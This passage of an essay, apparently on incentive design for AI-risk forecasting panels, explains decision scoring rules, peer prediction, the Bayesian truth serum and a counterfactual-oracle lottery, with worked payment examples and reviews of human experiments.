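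*Choice of project.* If the panel triggers pauses for 50 similar projects, the organisers could let one continue, chosen at random. Each project would still have a 2% chance of continuing, so the forecasters' incentives would not change. The total risk would be no lower than with 50 separate lotteries, but the organisers would know that they had exactly one project to watch and one panel to pay. Making that project safer than the forecasters had assumed would change the question they were answering. If the organisers left the most dangerous projects out of the draw, they could no longer pay for honest forecasts about them.

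Forecasters may already be uncertain enough about the decision to report honestly without an official lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers a lender who asks people which borrowers are likely to repay, then lends to the best prospects without randomising. Nobody knows who will get a loan while reports are still coming in, and in that model this uncertainty is enough to make honesty strictly best. Forecasters on an AI panel are similarly uncertain, because none of them knows what the other nine will report. But this uncertainty is a poor substitute for a lottery when the forecasters' evidence overlaps. The forecaster with the alarming test result was also unsure whether the work would continue, but did better by reporting 15% because the work would continue only if colleagues had found nothing.

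*Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes making forecasters compete, which reduces the need for randomising. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. If the decision-maker picks an option that is easy to predict, everyone's score rises together, so nobody gains by steering the decision towards it. The decision-maker can then take the preferred option every time, or randomise only among options that would be acceptable if the true risks were known.

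The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but the organisers need a panel because its members know different things. Forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about an option that the decision-maker rejects. Wildly exaggerating its risk is unstable, because a rival could understate the risk enough for the decision-maker to choose that option, and then win the comparison, but smaller lies can go unpunished. After a trigger, the rejected option is continuing the work, which is the option that the trigger question is about.

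### Paying one adviser a share of the result

The organisers could pay for a good decision instead of accurate probabilities. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision-maker who always follows the expert's recommendation and gives the expert a share in the outcome. What is best for the decision-maker is then also best for the expert, and the organisers don't have to run a lottery.

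Suppose the organisers value safe completion of the AI project at $5 million, a pause at $4 million and a disaster at zero, so they should pause if the risk of disaster is above 20%. An adviser paid 0.1% of these values would get $5,000 if the work continued safely, $4,000 if it stopped and nothing after a disaster. If the adviser believed the risk was 30%, they would expect $3,500 from continuing, so they would recommend a pause. If they believed it was 10%, they would expect $4,500 and recommend continuing.

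The organisers can learn a little more by selling the adviser extra shares at rising prices. The adviser will keep buying until the next share costs more than they expect it to pay, so the number they buy shows how well they expect the recommended action to turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the organisers cannot strictly reward honesty about anything else in the outcome of that action. If they did, the adviser would have a reason to recommend whichever action had the most predictable outcome. In the example, an adviser who recommends continuing reveals the risk by how many shares they buy. If they recommend a pause, their purchases don't reveal the risk of continuing, because a share is worth the same to them whether they think that risk is 30% or 60%.

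The scheme also requires a monetary value for every outcome, including the disaster. A company can hand out shares in its profits, but those profits may not reflect most of the harm to the public. A regulator has no profits to share, so it would have to write the values into a contract.

Shares give each member of a panel a reason to exaggerate. Suppose four advisers report 15% and a fifth, who still believes 30% after hearing them, holds the share described above. If the fifth reports honestly, the average is 18% and the work continues. If the fifth reports 40%, the work stops and the fifth's expected payment rises from $3,500 to $4,000, with no penalty for the false report.

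Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their scheme to several experts, but the organisers must ask for much more than a probability. In their example, each expert reports their private evidence, predicts what evidence the others hold, and says what they would recommend for each combination of evidence the group might hold. The organisers then apply these recommendations to the evidence reported. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, provided the experts would agree if they had the same evidence.

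However, no expert may profit if the project fails, so nobody can earn money by betting against it. The organisers also cannot generally pay experts according to how much their evidence changes the forecast. Someone whose information turns out to be useless can still expect to be paid, and the authors can only suggest setting each expert's share in advance according to how valuable their information is likely to be. In 2014 Chen and colleagues left open how to divide credit among several advisers, and in 2023 Wang and Pfeiffer still described payment for conflicting advice as unsolved.

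### An oracle whose answers sometimes go unread

AI safety researchers have proposed a lottery with the same structure for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, the worry that an oracle's predictions could change the outcome goes back to Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In their "counterfactual oracle" design, a random event sometimes hides the system's answer from everyone. When the answer is hidden, an automatic process compares it with what happened and rewards the system. If people read the answer, the system gets no reward. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer, and it gains nothing by using the answer to influence people.

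The AI panel could work in the same way. The organisers would hold the lottery before opening the ten forecasts. In 2% of cases they would leave them sealed, let the work continue and score the forecasts two years later. In the other 98% they would read the forecasts, follow the trigger and pay nothing. Every forecast would have the same 2% chance of being scored, so the payments would be proper even without dividing them by 2%. That division, which multiplies them by 50, would only restore their usual size.

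This version is easier to promise, because no official has to read a warning and then ignore it. But it is just as dangerous, since a project with a 30% risk still adds a 0.6% chance of disaster. Ten forecasters who had each privately put the risk at 30% might also not keep quiet as the work went ahead. And the organisers would lose most of the evidence from safe projects, because they would score an average of 1.6 out of 80 instead of all 80.

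The work must actually continue in the sealed cases. If a regulator might stop it for other reasons, the forecasters will predict the risk when nobody hears from the panel, which may be much lower than the risk if the work continues.

### Hiding the trigger question in a batch

The organisers might try to avoid withholding any pause by mixing the trigger question with others that will resolve. Suppose they ask 50 questions, 49 of which will resolve, and pay each forecaster for those 49. If the forecasters cannot tell which question won't resolve, each answer has a 98% chance of affecting their pay, so they do best by answering all 50 honestly.

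If forecasters can tell which question could trigger the pause, the other 49 questions give no protection. The total payment is a sum of separate scores, so a forecaster can answer those 49 honestly, write anything on the trigger question and lose nothing. Chen and colleagues compare a decision market to an exam that a busy teaching assistant marks by picking one question from each paper. Students can safely skip a question that will never be marked, so they prepare for everything only if any question might be picked and the assistant gives extra weight to questions that are less likely to be picked.

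Forecasters who can make a good guess at which question is the trigger lose most of their incentive to report honestly on it, even if they aren't certain. A forecaster who believes 40% and reports 35% normally expects to lose 0.0025 by doing so. If they are 90% sure that they have found the trigger question, the expected loss falls to 0.00025.

A question about a named AI system and a million deaths will stand out among questions about elections and inflation. To disguise it, the organisers would need to ask about other AI projects that looked just as dangerous, and keep secret which project the trigger applied to. But to resolve those other questions, they would have to let the projects run even if the forecasts were alarming, which is the same risk they take by withholding the pause.

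## Peer prediction: paying for reports that predict another expert's report

In *peer prediction*, the organisers pay each forecaster according to how well their report predicts a colleague's report. This doesn't require knowing whether the event happens, so they can pay on the day the reports come in, and the payments are the same whether or not the work stops. A lottery that sometimes withholds the pause would give the organisers a few outcomes to score, but only by letting dangerous work continue.

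Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction for reviews of products, academic papers and grant proposals, whose quality nobody may ever measure directly. They also considered outcomes that depend on the reports. For example, an admissions committee member who can block a candidate can always make the outcome match a negative rating. A forecaster who can trigger a pause can likewise change the outcome they are forecasting.

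### How a report becomes a forecast

Simply paying people for agreeing with each other discourages unusual reports. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who dislikes it still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so a payment for agreement would tempt her to say she liked it.

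Her bad experience has nevertheless raised the chance of another bad one from 35% to 46%. Peer prediction uses this change by rewarding her for moving the forecast of the next report in the right direction, even if that report will probably differ from hers.

The same method could work for the forecaster who saw an alarming test result. Suppose everyone, including the organisers, agrees beforehand that one forecaster in five will find alarming evidence. A forecaster who finds some thinks there is a 50% chance that any given colleague has too, while one who finds none puts that chance at 12.5%. The organisers then take four steps.

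1. They ask each forecaster to report privately either "alarm" or "nothing".
2. For each forecaster, they pick a colleague at random. The colleague's report is the *reference report*.
3. They turn the forecaster's report into a forecast of the reference report. "Alarm" becomes a 50% chance that the colleague reports an alarm, and "nothing" becomes a 12.5% chance.
4. They score that forecast against the reference report with a proper scoring rule.

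With the quadratic rule and honest colleagues, the payments are as follows.

| Report | Payment if the colleague reports "alarm" | Payment if the colleague reports "nothing" | Expected payment after finding an alarm | Expected payment after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alarm" | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.75 |
| "Nothing" | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.61 | **0.89** |

In both cases, an honest report earns the highest expected score, because it leads the organisers to score exactly the forecast that the person believes. Lying lowers that score by 0.14, much more than the 0.0025 a forecaster loses by shading 40% down to 35%, because with only two possible reports nobody can lie by a small amount.

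This depends on the colleague being honest. Miller et al. prove that honest reporting is a *truthful equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is truthful. A score based on a real outcome gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes honesty the best choice whatever the colleagues do.

Peer prediction also rewards effort, unlike a fixed fee. In the example, a forecaster who looks for evidence and reports it honestly earns 0.863 on average, while one who doesn't look and says "nothing" earns 0.834. The organisers can widen this gap by multiplying all the payments by the same number. To make a search costing $2,000 worthwhile, they would need a maximum payment of more than $70,000.

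The trigger needs a probability of disaster, which a count of alarms doesn't provide. The organisers could calculate it if they knew how likely a disaster was after one alarm, two alarms and so on, or they could ask forecasters for rough probabilities. Miller and colleagues show how to elicit rough probabilities when there are only two possibilities, such as a system that would cause the disaster and one that would not, and when stronger signals always point more strongly to one of them. The organisers divide the scale into equal ranges, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and each forecaster names the range that contains their belief. The organisers take the middle of that range as the forecaster's belief, work out what someone with that belief would expect a colleague to say, and score that prediction with the quadratic rule. With five ranges, the first boundary would fall on the panel's 20% threshold.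 Miller and colleagues left open whether forecasters would still give honest rough reports in more complicated cases.

### What everyone has to know in advance

To turn "alarm" into the right forecast, the organisers must know how likely a colleague is to have found the same thing, and the forecasters must agree with the organisers' figures. Theorists usually get this agreement by assuming a *common prior*, meaning that all forecasters with the same evidence would hold the same beliefs.

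Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings, which is realistic for a website with thousands of reviews. The organisers of an AI panel could keep a similar record even if a pause prevented the disaster, because it would consist of experts' reports. But they would need many panels on similar systems before they could learn much from the record about the next panel.

The payments can reward a false report when a forecaster knows something that the organisers' figures leave out. Suppose the alarming test result is confidential, so the forecaster who has seen it thinks there is only a 20% chance that a given colleague will report an alarm. The organisers still treat "alarm" as a forecast of 50%. An honest report then earns an expected 0.75, while "nothing" earns an expected 0.83. In this example, anyone who puts the chance of a colleague's alarm below about 31% expects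 to earn more by reporting "nothing". This is a serious flaw in a panel meant to bring out evidence that few people have.

Miller and colleagues compare this problem to that of a "yes man" who says what he expects the boss to think. They suggest asking about each kind of evidence separately, or letting people report whatever else they know about the likely answers. People whose prior beliefs differ from the organisers' could also report those beliefs, ideally before they see any evidence.

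*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that if organisers collect only signals, no payment rule makes honesty strictly best for every possible set of prior beliefs. Two forecasters who started from different beliefs and saw different evidence may expect the same reports from their colleagues, and the same answer then gives both the highest expected payment.

The forecasters' evidence must also be correlated only because it reflects the same danger. Miller and colleagues assume that once a product's true quality is known, one buyer's experience reveals nothing more about another's. If all ten panellists relied on the same faulty test, they would agree and earn high payments even though they were wrong. The AI forecasting models in Abaluck's proposal might have this problem if their developers trained them on much the same data.

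Finally, forecasters must not know the reference report when they give their own, but they don't all have to report at once. In another version of the method, each forecaster sees the earlier reports, and the organisers score their report against a later one. The last few forecasters have to report simultaneously, because the final one would otherwise have no later report to predict.

### Why false agreement can pay better

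Even when all these assumptions hold, forecasters can earn more by ignoring their evidence. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of Alice, who believes there is an 80% chance that the plumber she has hired is good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones satisfy 15%, so she expects a 75% chance of good work.

If the work is good, Alice thinks there is an 87% chance that another customer will be satisfied too. If it is bad, she thinks there is a 61% chance that another customer will also be dissatisfied. A review site pays her $1.54 if her report and another customer's are both positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ.

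| What Alice found | Expected payment for "positive" | Expected payment for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.87 × $1.54 = **$1.34** | 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad work | 0.39 × $1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × $2.62 = **$1.60** |

If the other customer is honest, Alice gains $1 by being honest, whichever kind of work she received. Since she receives good work three-quarters of the time, she earns about $1.40 on average by being honest.

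Suppose that all the customers say "negative" whatever happened. Every report matches, so everyone earns $2.62. A customer who said "positive" instead would earn nothing. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which everyone gives a report that ignores their signal and nobody gains by being the only one to change. Always saying "positive" is another one, and it pays $1.54, which is also more than honest reporting pays.

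Honest customers sometimes disagree and lose the payment, which they could avoid by all giving the same answer. Jurca and Faltings show that, with two possible answers and a single reference report, at least one uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty. They also design payment tables that resist some kinds of collusion by comparing each report with several others.

Forecasters on the AI panel would be tempted to keep quiet, because they earn the most when the panel never raises an alarm. If everyone reports "nothing", each forecaster earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.86 if everyone is honest. A forecaster who finds alarming evidence and reports it while the others report "nothing" earns 0.75.

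The organisers could reverse this by adding 0.25 to a forecaster's payment whenever the colleague reports an alarm. Forecasters don't control their colleague's report, so the bonus doesn't change anyone's incentive to be honest. But everyone would then earn most if they all reported alarms, which would give the panel a reason to stop every project. With this kind of payment, the organisers can choose whether always reporting an alarm or never reporting one pays best, but they can't make honesty pay more than both.

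### Repairs that need many similar questions

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to make uninformative reports unprofitable by asking each person several questions. Suppose customers rate many plumbers. The organisers pay two customers $1 each if they agree about a plumber they have both hired. The organisers then compare the first customer's rating of a second plumber with the other's rating of a third, and take back $1 if those ratings match.

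People who always say "negative" match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. With the probabilities from the plumber example, honest customers match 80.5% of the time on the same plumber and 62.5% of the time on different plumbers, so they earn $0.18 on average.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method works for yes-or-no questions on which honest people tend to agree. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) extended it to questions with more than two possible answers, with a method called Correlated Agreement. The organisers reward any pair of answers that honest people would give together more often than by chance, even if the two answers differ. They have to know which pairs these are or learn them from a large number of questions.

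Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, removed the need for this knowledge. The method needs at least twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so four are enough for yes-or-no questions. The organisers divide the questions into two batches. For two forecasters, they count how often in each batch

- both say yes (a),
- only the first says yes (b),
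- only the second says yes (c),
- both say no (d).

They calculate ad − bc, the determinant of the table of counts, for each batch and base the payment on the product of the two results. A forecaster who always says no makes a and b zero, so the payment is zero. A forecaster who sometimes lies at random reduces the expected payment by a fixed proportion, whatever the colleague does. Honesty is therefore the best choice even if the colleague is partly dishonest, as long as the colleague's answers contain some information. The one exception is that a forecaster who always gives the opposite of the true answer earns as much as an honest one.

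Kong's method allows forecasters to hold different prior beliefs, but it assumes that all the questions look alike before anyone has studied them. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) points out that this is unrealistic even for online maps, where users answer questions about very different places. Few questions closely resemble a trigger question about a named AI system, and the organisers would need several about systems that posed the same kind of danger and seemed equally likely to be dangerous.

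If the questions visibly differ, forecasters can earn money by repeating what everyone knows. Suppose half of the AI projects are reputed to be dangerous and the other half safe. Forecasters who repeat these reputations always agree about the same project, and their reports on different projects match half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, they would earn an average of $0.50 without examining any project.

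Kong also assumes that each forecaster treats every question the same way, for instance by always being honest or by lying at the same rate on all of them. Someone who wants to prevent one particular pause will violate this assumption, because they can answer the other questions honestly and lie only about the project they care about.

More generally, a person's answer to one question may depend on their evidence about others. *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives the example of people taking multiple-choice tests, who avoid choosing the same letter five times in a row even when they believe it is right. The usual proofs assume that people don't answer this way. Zhang and Schoenebeck searched by computer through examples with three possible answers and found cases in which Correlated Agreement rewards answering this way. A person who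 had seen the evidence on two questions could earn more by lying for some combinations of evidence, even though the other person was honest.

In their repair, the organisers pay Alice by comparing her answer to one question with two of Bob's answers, one to the same question and one to a question she never saw. They also shuffle the order of the questions separately for each person. Alice then learns nothing useful about her payment from her evidence on the other questions, so honesty is again her best strategy. The repair needs roughly as many questions as before. But it still assumes that the questions are alike and that people have no information about them beyond the evidence the organisers want. These assumptions exclude the project with a reputation and the forecaster who can recognise the trigger question.

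### A repair for a single question

A trigger panel would do better with a method that needs only one question. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) provides such a method, which uses three people and does not require the organisers to know any probabilities.

Bob and Chloe privately report what they have found. Alice forecasts Bob's report, sees Chloe's report and then revises her forecast. The organisers pay Alice for the accuracy of both forecasts, using the logarithmic scoring rule. In one of the two versions that Schoenebeck and Yu set out in their slides, they pay Bob

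log(revised probability of Bob's report) − log(first probability of Bob's report).

Suppose Alice first thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob will report an alarm. She then learns that Chloe has reported one and raises her forecast to 60%. With natural logarithms, Bob earns 0.69 if he reported an alarm and loses 0.56 if he reported no alarm. When Bob reports, he doesn't know what Chloe said. But if he has found alarming evidence, he has reason to think that Chloe has too and that Alice will raise her forecast, so an honest report is his best choice.

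In this version, Chloe's own report doesn't affect her payment. But the organisers randomly choose which of the two experts takes Bob's role, so both have a reason to be honest.

If Bob and Chloe always say "nothing", Alice's first forecast of Bob's report soon becomes certain. Chloe's report doesn't improve it, and Bob earns zero. Schoenebeck and Yu adjust Chloe's payment so that the total paid to all three depends on how much Chloe's report improves Alice's forecast of Bob's. They prove that honest reporting gives a higher total than any other equilibrium, except those in which people swap the labels, such as saying "alarm" when they mean "nothing".

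This removes two of the main objections to the original method, because forecasters no longer earn the most by staying silent and the organisers no longer supply the figures. The three forecasters must still have a common prior. They must also keep their evidence to themselves until the right moment, which is hard for specialists who discuss the same few AI systems with each other. The organisers still have to work out what the reports imply about the chance of a disaster.

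### Experiments with peer prediction

Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams ran the first experiment on peer prediction in 2014. As Lehmann describes it, they recruited people through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a simple game many times. In each round, a player received one of two signals and gave one of two reports. The researchers explained in general terms how the game worked and showed players what they would earn in each of the four outcomes.

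In the experiment, players paid by peer prediction quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A control group that received a fixed payment each round, whatever they reported, was more truthful.

Lehmann points out that the design made cheating unusually easy, because the players could see the payments and had many rounds to learn. Honesty also took no effort, since they only had to repeat a signal they were given. A forecaster who has to spend a week looking for evidence may not bother for a fixed fee, so peer prediction might compare better in that case. But a standing panel of experts would also work together repeatedly, and its members could probably understand the payments at least as well as the MTurk players.

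Other results are more encouraging. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, cite three studies of related methods, published between 2012 and 2016, in which people did report truthfully. They call the overall record mixed.

In 2020, Mandal and colleagues studied whether peer prediction could help with long-term forecasts, which are closer to what an AI panel would make. They also recruited people through MTurk, and they paid one group using a combination of a proper scoring rule and Correlated Agreement. They found that this combination made people more engaged and inferred that it would give the most accurate long-term forecasts.

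Lehmann rejects that inference, because the experiment didn't test long-term forecasting. In every group, the average error was worse than random guessing would produce. The researchers also compared the participants' reports with averages from an earlier forecasting tournament, not with each other's reports. The tournament's organisers had paid for accuracy, so the participants were trying to match people who already had a reason to be honest. They had no chance to settle on a false answer together, as the players in the 2014 experiment did, so the results are weak evidence about whether a real panel would.

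### Cheap cues and spot checks

The repairs that make honesty the best-paid equilibrium generally assume that people have only one thing to report about each question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that people can usually observe something else with much less effort. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, can look at the length or the number of spelling mistakes, and they will agree about those more often than about the quality of the argument.

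Gao and colleagues prove that a payment scheme cannot rule out this kind of coordination if it relies on reports alone and the organisers don't know the underlying probabilities. Under any such scheme, there is some situation in which honest, careful reporting is not the equilibrium that pays everyone the most. For an AI panel, the easily observed cue might be the size of the training run, the developer's reputation or someone else's published forecast.

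One response is to check some of the reports. In a class, a teaching assistant could grade a few of the essays, and the organisers could pay students for matching the assistant's grades on those and each other's grades on the rest. Gao and colleagues found that a simpler scheme, which pays a fixed amount for each unchecked essay, can work with fewer checks than this combination.

Suppose an essay can get one of two grades. A student who grades it carefully, at a cost of $3 in effort, is right 90% of the time, while a quick glance costs nothing and is right 60% of the time. If the assistant checks the essay, the student earns $100 for matching the assistant's grade, which is always correct. If the assistant doesn't check it, the student gets a fixed payment. Careful grading therefore raises the student's expected payment by $30 times the chance of a check, so the assistant needs to check just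 over 10% of the essays for that gain to exceed the $3 cost.

Suppose the organisers pay students $100 for agreeing with each other on the unchecked essays. If they all grade by glancing at the same feature, they always agree and earn $100. If they all grade carefully and make their mistakes independently, they agree 82% of the time and earn $82 on average. The assistant would have to check about 44% of the essays for careful grading to pay better.

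The fixed payment gives students no reason to copy each other, so the checks only have to outweigh the effort of reporting honestly. Peer prediction also rewards conformity, so the checks must outweigh that reward too. The theorem applies to any peer-prediction method that would pay more for reporting the low-effort cue than for honest reports if honesty took no extra effort and nobody checked. Gao and colleagues show that, under natural conditions, this covers all the suitable methods they know of, including Correlated Agreement. The simpler scheme also makes honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do. Two members of Gao's team had already used a scheme of this kind in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

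The AI panel has no equivalent of the teaching assistant, so the only direct check is to let the work continue. The theorem also assumes that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reports, but under a pause trigger it does. Suppose organisers ran a lottery and, to make up for the small number of checks, also paid for agreement in the unscored cases. The checks would then also have to outweigh the reward for conformity, so the organisers could have to let a larger number of dangerous projects continue.

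## The Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Peer prediction in its original form works only if the organisers already know how likely two forecasters are to have found the same evidence. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT removed that requirement with the *Bayesian truth serum*, which uses the respondents' own predictions instead. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The organisers pay more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. As in peer prediction, they don't have to wait for an outcome.

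### How the scoring works

Each respondent gets an answer score and a prediction score. The answer score is

log(actual share of the answer ÷ geometric mean of its predicted shares).

The geometric mean of two predictions is the square root of their product, so for 10% and 40% it is 20%. If 40% of respondents choose the answer, each person who chose it scores log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. If only 10% choose it, each of them loses 0.69.

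For the prediction score, the organisers take each possible answer and calculate

actual share × log(predicted share ÷ actual share).

The prediction score is the sum of these results multiplied by a positive weight. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less, so respondents do best by predicting honestly.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, point out that with a weight of 1, all respondents' scores add up to zero. The organisers therefore know their total bill in advance, and a panel that always says "no" earns no more in total than an honest one. This is better than ordinary peer prediction, where always saying "no" could pay everyone more than honesty. But the group still has no financial reason to prefer honesty, and Lehmann notes that the serum has untruthful equilibria that pay at least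 as well.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the logic with a question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. They therefore expect the others' lower predictions to pull the group's average prediction below their own estimate, so "yes" should turn out more common than predicted. People who have never exaggerated can reason the same way about "no". Each person therefore expects the honest answer to score best, even if they know they are in a minority.

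### Is the risk above 20%?

Suppose the organisers put this question to a large panel. One AI system in seven is badly flawed. If a system is flawed, 80% of forecasters find alarming evidence about it, and if it is sound, 10% do. A forecaster who finds some puts the risk of disaster at 30%, answers "yes" and predicts that 50% of the panel will too. One who finds nothing puts the risk at about 7%, answers "no" and predicts that 12.5% will say "yes". (These are the same chances of a colleague's alarm as in the peer prediction example.)

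| | Flawed system | Sound system |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering "yes" | 80% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "yes" | 38% | 14% |
| Answer score for "yes" | 0.75 | −0.36 |
| Answer score for "no" | −1.03 | 0.08 |

A forecaster who has found alarming evidence thinks there is a 57% chance that the system is flawed. They expect to score 0.27 by saying "yes" and −0.55 by saying "no". One who has found nothing puts that chance below 4%, and expects 0.04 for "no" and −0.32 for "yes". Both therefore expect to score higher by answering honestly, and the organisers can calculate the scores without knowing how often systems are flawed or how often forecasters notice.

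The answer score has the same form as one of the payments in the three-person method from the previous section, where Bob earned more if Alice's prediction of his report improved after she saw Chloe's. Schoenebeck and Yu explain that the truth serum uses figures from the whole group instead. It replaces Alice's revised prediction with the actual share and her first prediction with the geometric mean.

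### Large panels and multiple-choice answers

With the figures above, the serum fails in a panel of ten, because a forecaster who has found nothing expects an answer score of 0.05 for an honest "no" and 0.21 for a false "yes". One false "yes" adds ten percentage points to the share of "yes" answers, which is usually small, and this is often enough to make "yes" look surprisingly common. In a panel of 20, a false "yes" has an expected score of −0.06, and an honest "no" is again the better answer. As a rough guide, Lehmann says organisers need at least 16 people to check a prediction that one person in 16 will give a particular answer.

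Prelec's proof also assumes that respondents share a common prior, though the organisers need not know what it is. If this assumption held, everyone who gave the same answer would make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that in practice those predictions vary considerably. Lehmann adds that researchers could easily check the assumption in their own data, but that no study has reported doing so.

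The answers must be categories, so the organisers cannot ask for a probability. They could ask whether the risk is above 20%, or offer ranges such as 0–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–50% and 50–100%. Either way, they lose information that may decide whether the work stops. In the panel where nine people believe 18% and the tenth believes 40%, the average is 20.2% and the work pauses. If the organisers use the middle of each range instead, they get nine answers of 15% and one of 35%, which average 17%, and the work continues.

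A plain yes-or-no question would need a different trigger, perhaps a pause when a third of the panel says "yes". One advantage is that nobody could gain extra influence by reporting 90% instead of 40%. Asking a separate question for every percentage point would preserve the detail of a percentage forecast, but Lehmann, discussing a related method, calls 100 such questions extremely cumbersome and tiring.

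More categories also make the scores less stable, because fewer people choose each one. If one person predicts zero for an answer, the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer is zero and its score is infinite. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, therefore made respondents predict at least 1% for every answer. A very low prediction above zero can also lower the mean substantially. If nine people predict 10% and the tenth predicts 0.01%, the geometric mean falls to 5%. A bloc of voters could exploit this effect.

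### Versions for three people

In 2012 Witkowski and Parkes devised a version that works with as few as three people. To pay Alice, the organisers start from Bob's prediction of how likely a colleague is to say "yes". They raise it if Alice says "yes", lower it by the same amount if she says "no", and score the result against Chloe's answer with the quadratic rule.

Suppose Bob has found nothing and predicts a 12.5% chance that Chloe will say "yes". Alice's "yes" changes this forecast to 25%, and her "no" changes it to zero. If Alice has found alarming evidence, the chance given what she and Bob found is 26%, so an honest "yes" gives the better forecast. If she has found nothing either, the chance is 10.6%, which is closer to zero than to 25%, so an honest "no" is better. Alice doesn't see Bob's prediction, but in this example honesty is best whichever prediction he makes.

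This version works only for questions with two possible answers. Each payment also depends on one colleague's prediction and another's answer, so luck affects it more than in a big panel.

Radanovic and Faltings extended the method to more than two answers in 2013. Alice earns a reward only if a colleague gives the same answer, and the reward is 1 divided by the share the colleague predicted for that answer. If she has found alarming evidence, there is a 50% chance that the colleague also says "yes", having predicted a 50% share for "yes". An honest "yes" therefore earns an expected 0.5 × (1 / 0.5) = 1, while "no" earns an expected 0.57. If she has found nothing, "no" earns an expected 1 and "yes" earns 0.25.

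This version also assumes that people who give an answer expect it to be more common than other people do. That may fail when the answers are ranges of probability. Someone who puts the risk at 45% may think the panel is scattered across all five ranges, while someone who puts it at 19% may expect most colleagues to be just above 20%. The second person could then expect fewer answers in their own range than the first person does. Both versions still assume a common prior. Lehmann reports that Radanovic and Faltings later dropped that assumption too, by penalising people whose predictions don't fit their own answers.

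### What happened in experiments

Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without telling them that 24 were made up. They told one group that a scoring method "recently invented by an MIT professor" rewards honesty, and promised $25 to the top-scoring third. This group claimed to recognise 14% of the made-up items, compared with 20% in a control group.

Another group got 10 cents for every item they said they recognised, and they claimed to recognise 42% of the invented ones. When the researchers offered both the 10 cents and the truth serum, people again claimed 14%. However, the serum's one-in-three chance of $25 was worth about $8, more than the roughly $4 extra that people could have earned by claiming to know everything.

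In a second experiment, with 117 people, the researchers showed respondents their payment after every item. The control group claimed to recognise 24% of the invented items, and the truth serum group 13%. When respondents got a bonus of 25 cents for each item they said they recognised, the figures were 55% and 16%. In a fourth experiment, both groups had a reason to exaggerate. People who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the truth serum group.

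People tend to approve donations more readily when no money is at stake, and other researchers tested whether the serum removes this exaggeration. Barrage and Lee ran the first such test in *A penny for your thoughts* (2010) and found that the serum worked inconsistently. In *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2023), Lee ran a similar test with a choice between keeping $5 and giving it to children with cancer.

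| Study | In favour, real money | In favour, hypothetical | In favour, hypothetical with truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Lee (average of two votes) | 40% | 81% | 66% |
| Weaver and Prelec | 44% | 76% | 47% |
| Lee | 30% | 61% | 45% |

The serum removed nearly all of the exaggeration in Weaver and Prelec's experiment and about half or less in the other two. In Lee's experiment, adding a warning about the usual bias lowered the figure to 29.5%, the same as with real money. Lehmann reports that Barrage and Lee found an effect only among women and inexperienced respondents, so the serum may do little for a panel of experienced forecasters.

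Frank and colleagues tested the serum on thousands of online workers. In one experiment, people flipped a coin five times in private and earned an extra cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The control group reported 43% tails and the truth serum group 47%, so the serum removed a little over half of the bias.

Results are weaker for survey questions about attitudes and feelings. In *Incentives in surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that the serum had no effect on answers to ordinary questions about health and well-being. When they preselected an answer, the serum reduced people's bias toward keeping it in the well-being questions.

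Schoenegger had earlier found that the serum changed the answers to four out of seven questions about philosophical and moral views. Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat this result with 706 people and an analysis they had fixed in advance. They found no significant difference from the control group on any of the seven questions, although the difference on one question missed the cut-off for significance by less than 0.00001.

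Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, also chose their analysis in advance. They expected the serum to make their 877 participants admit to more socially undesirable attitudes, such as prejudice against older people. Participants instead admitted to fewer, averaging about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25 in the control group. The serum may have backfired, or the researchers may have been wrong about which answers people found embarrassing.

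### Payments or reassurance?

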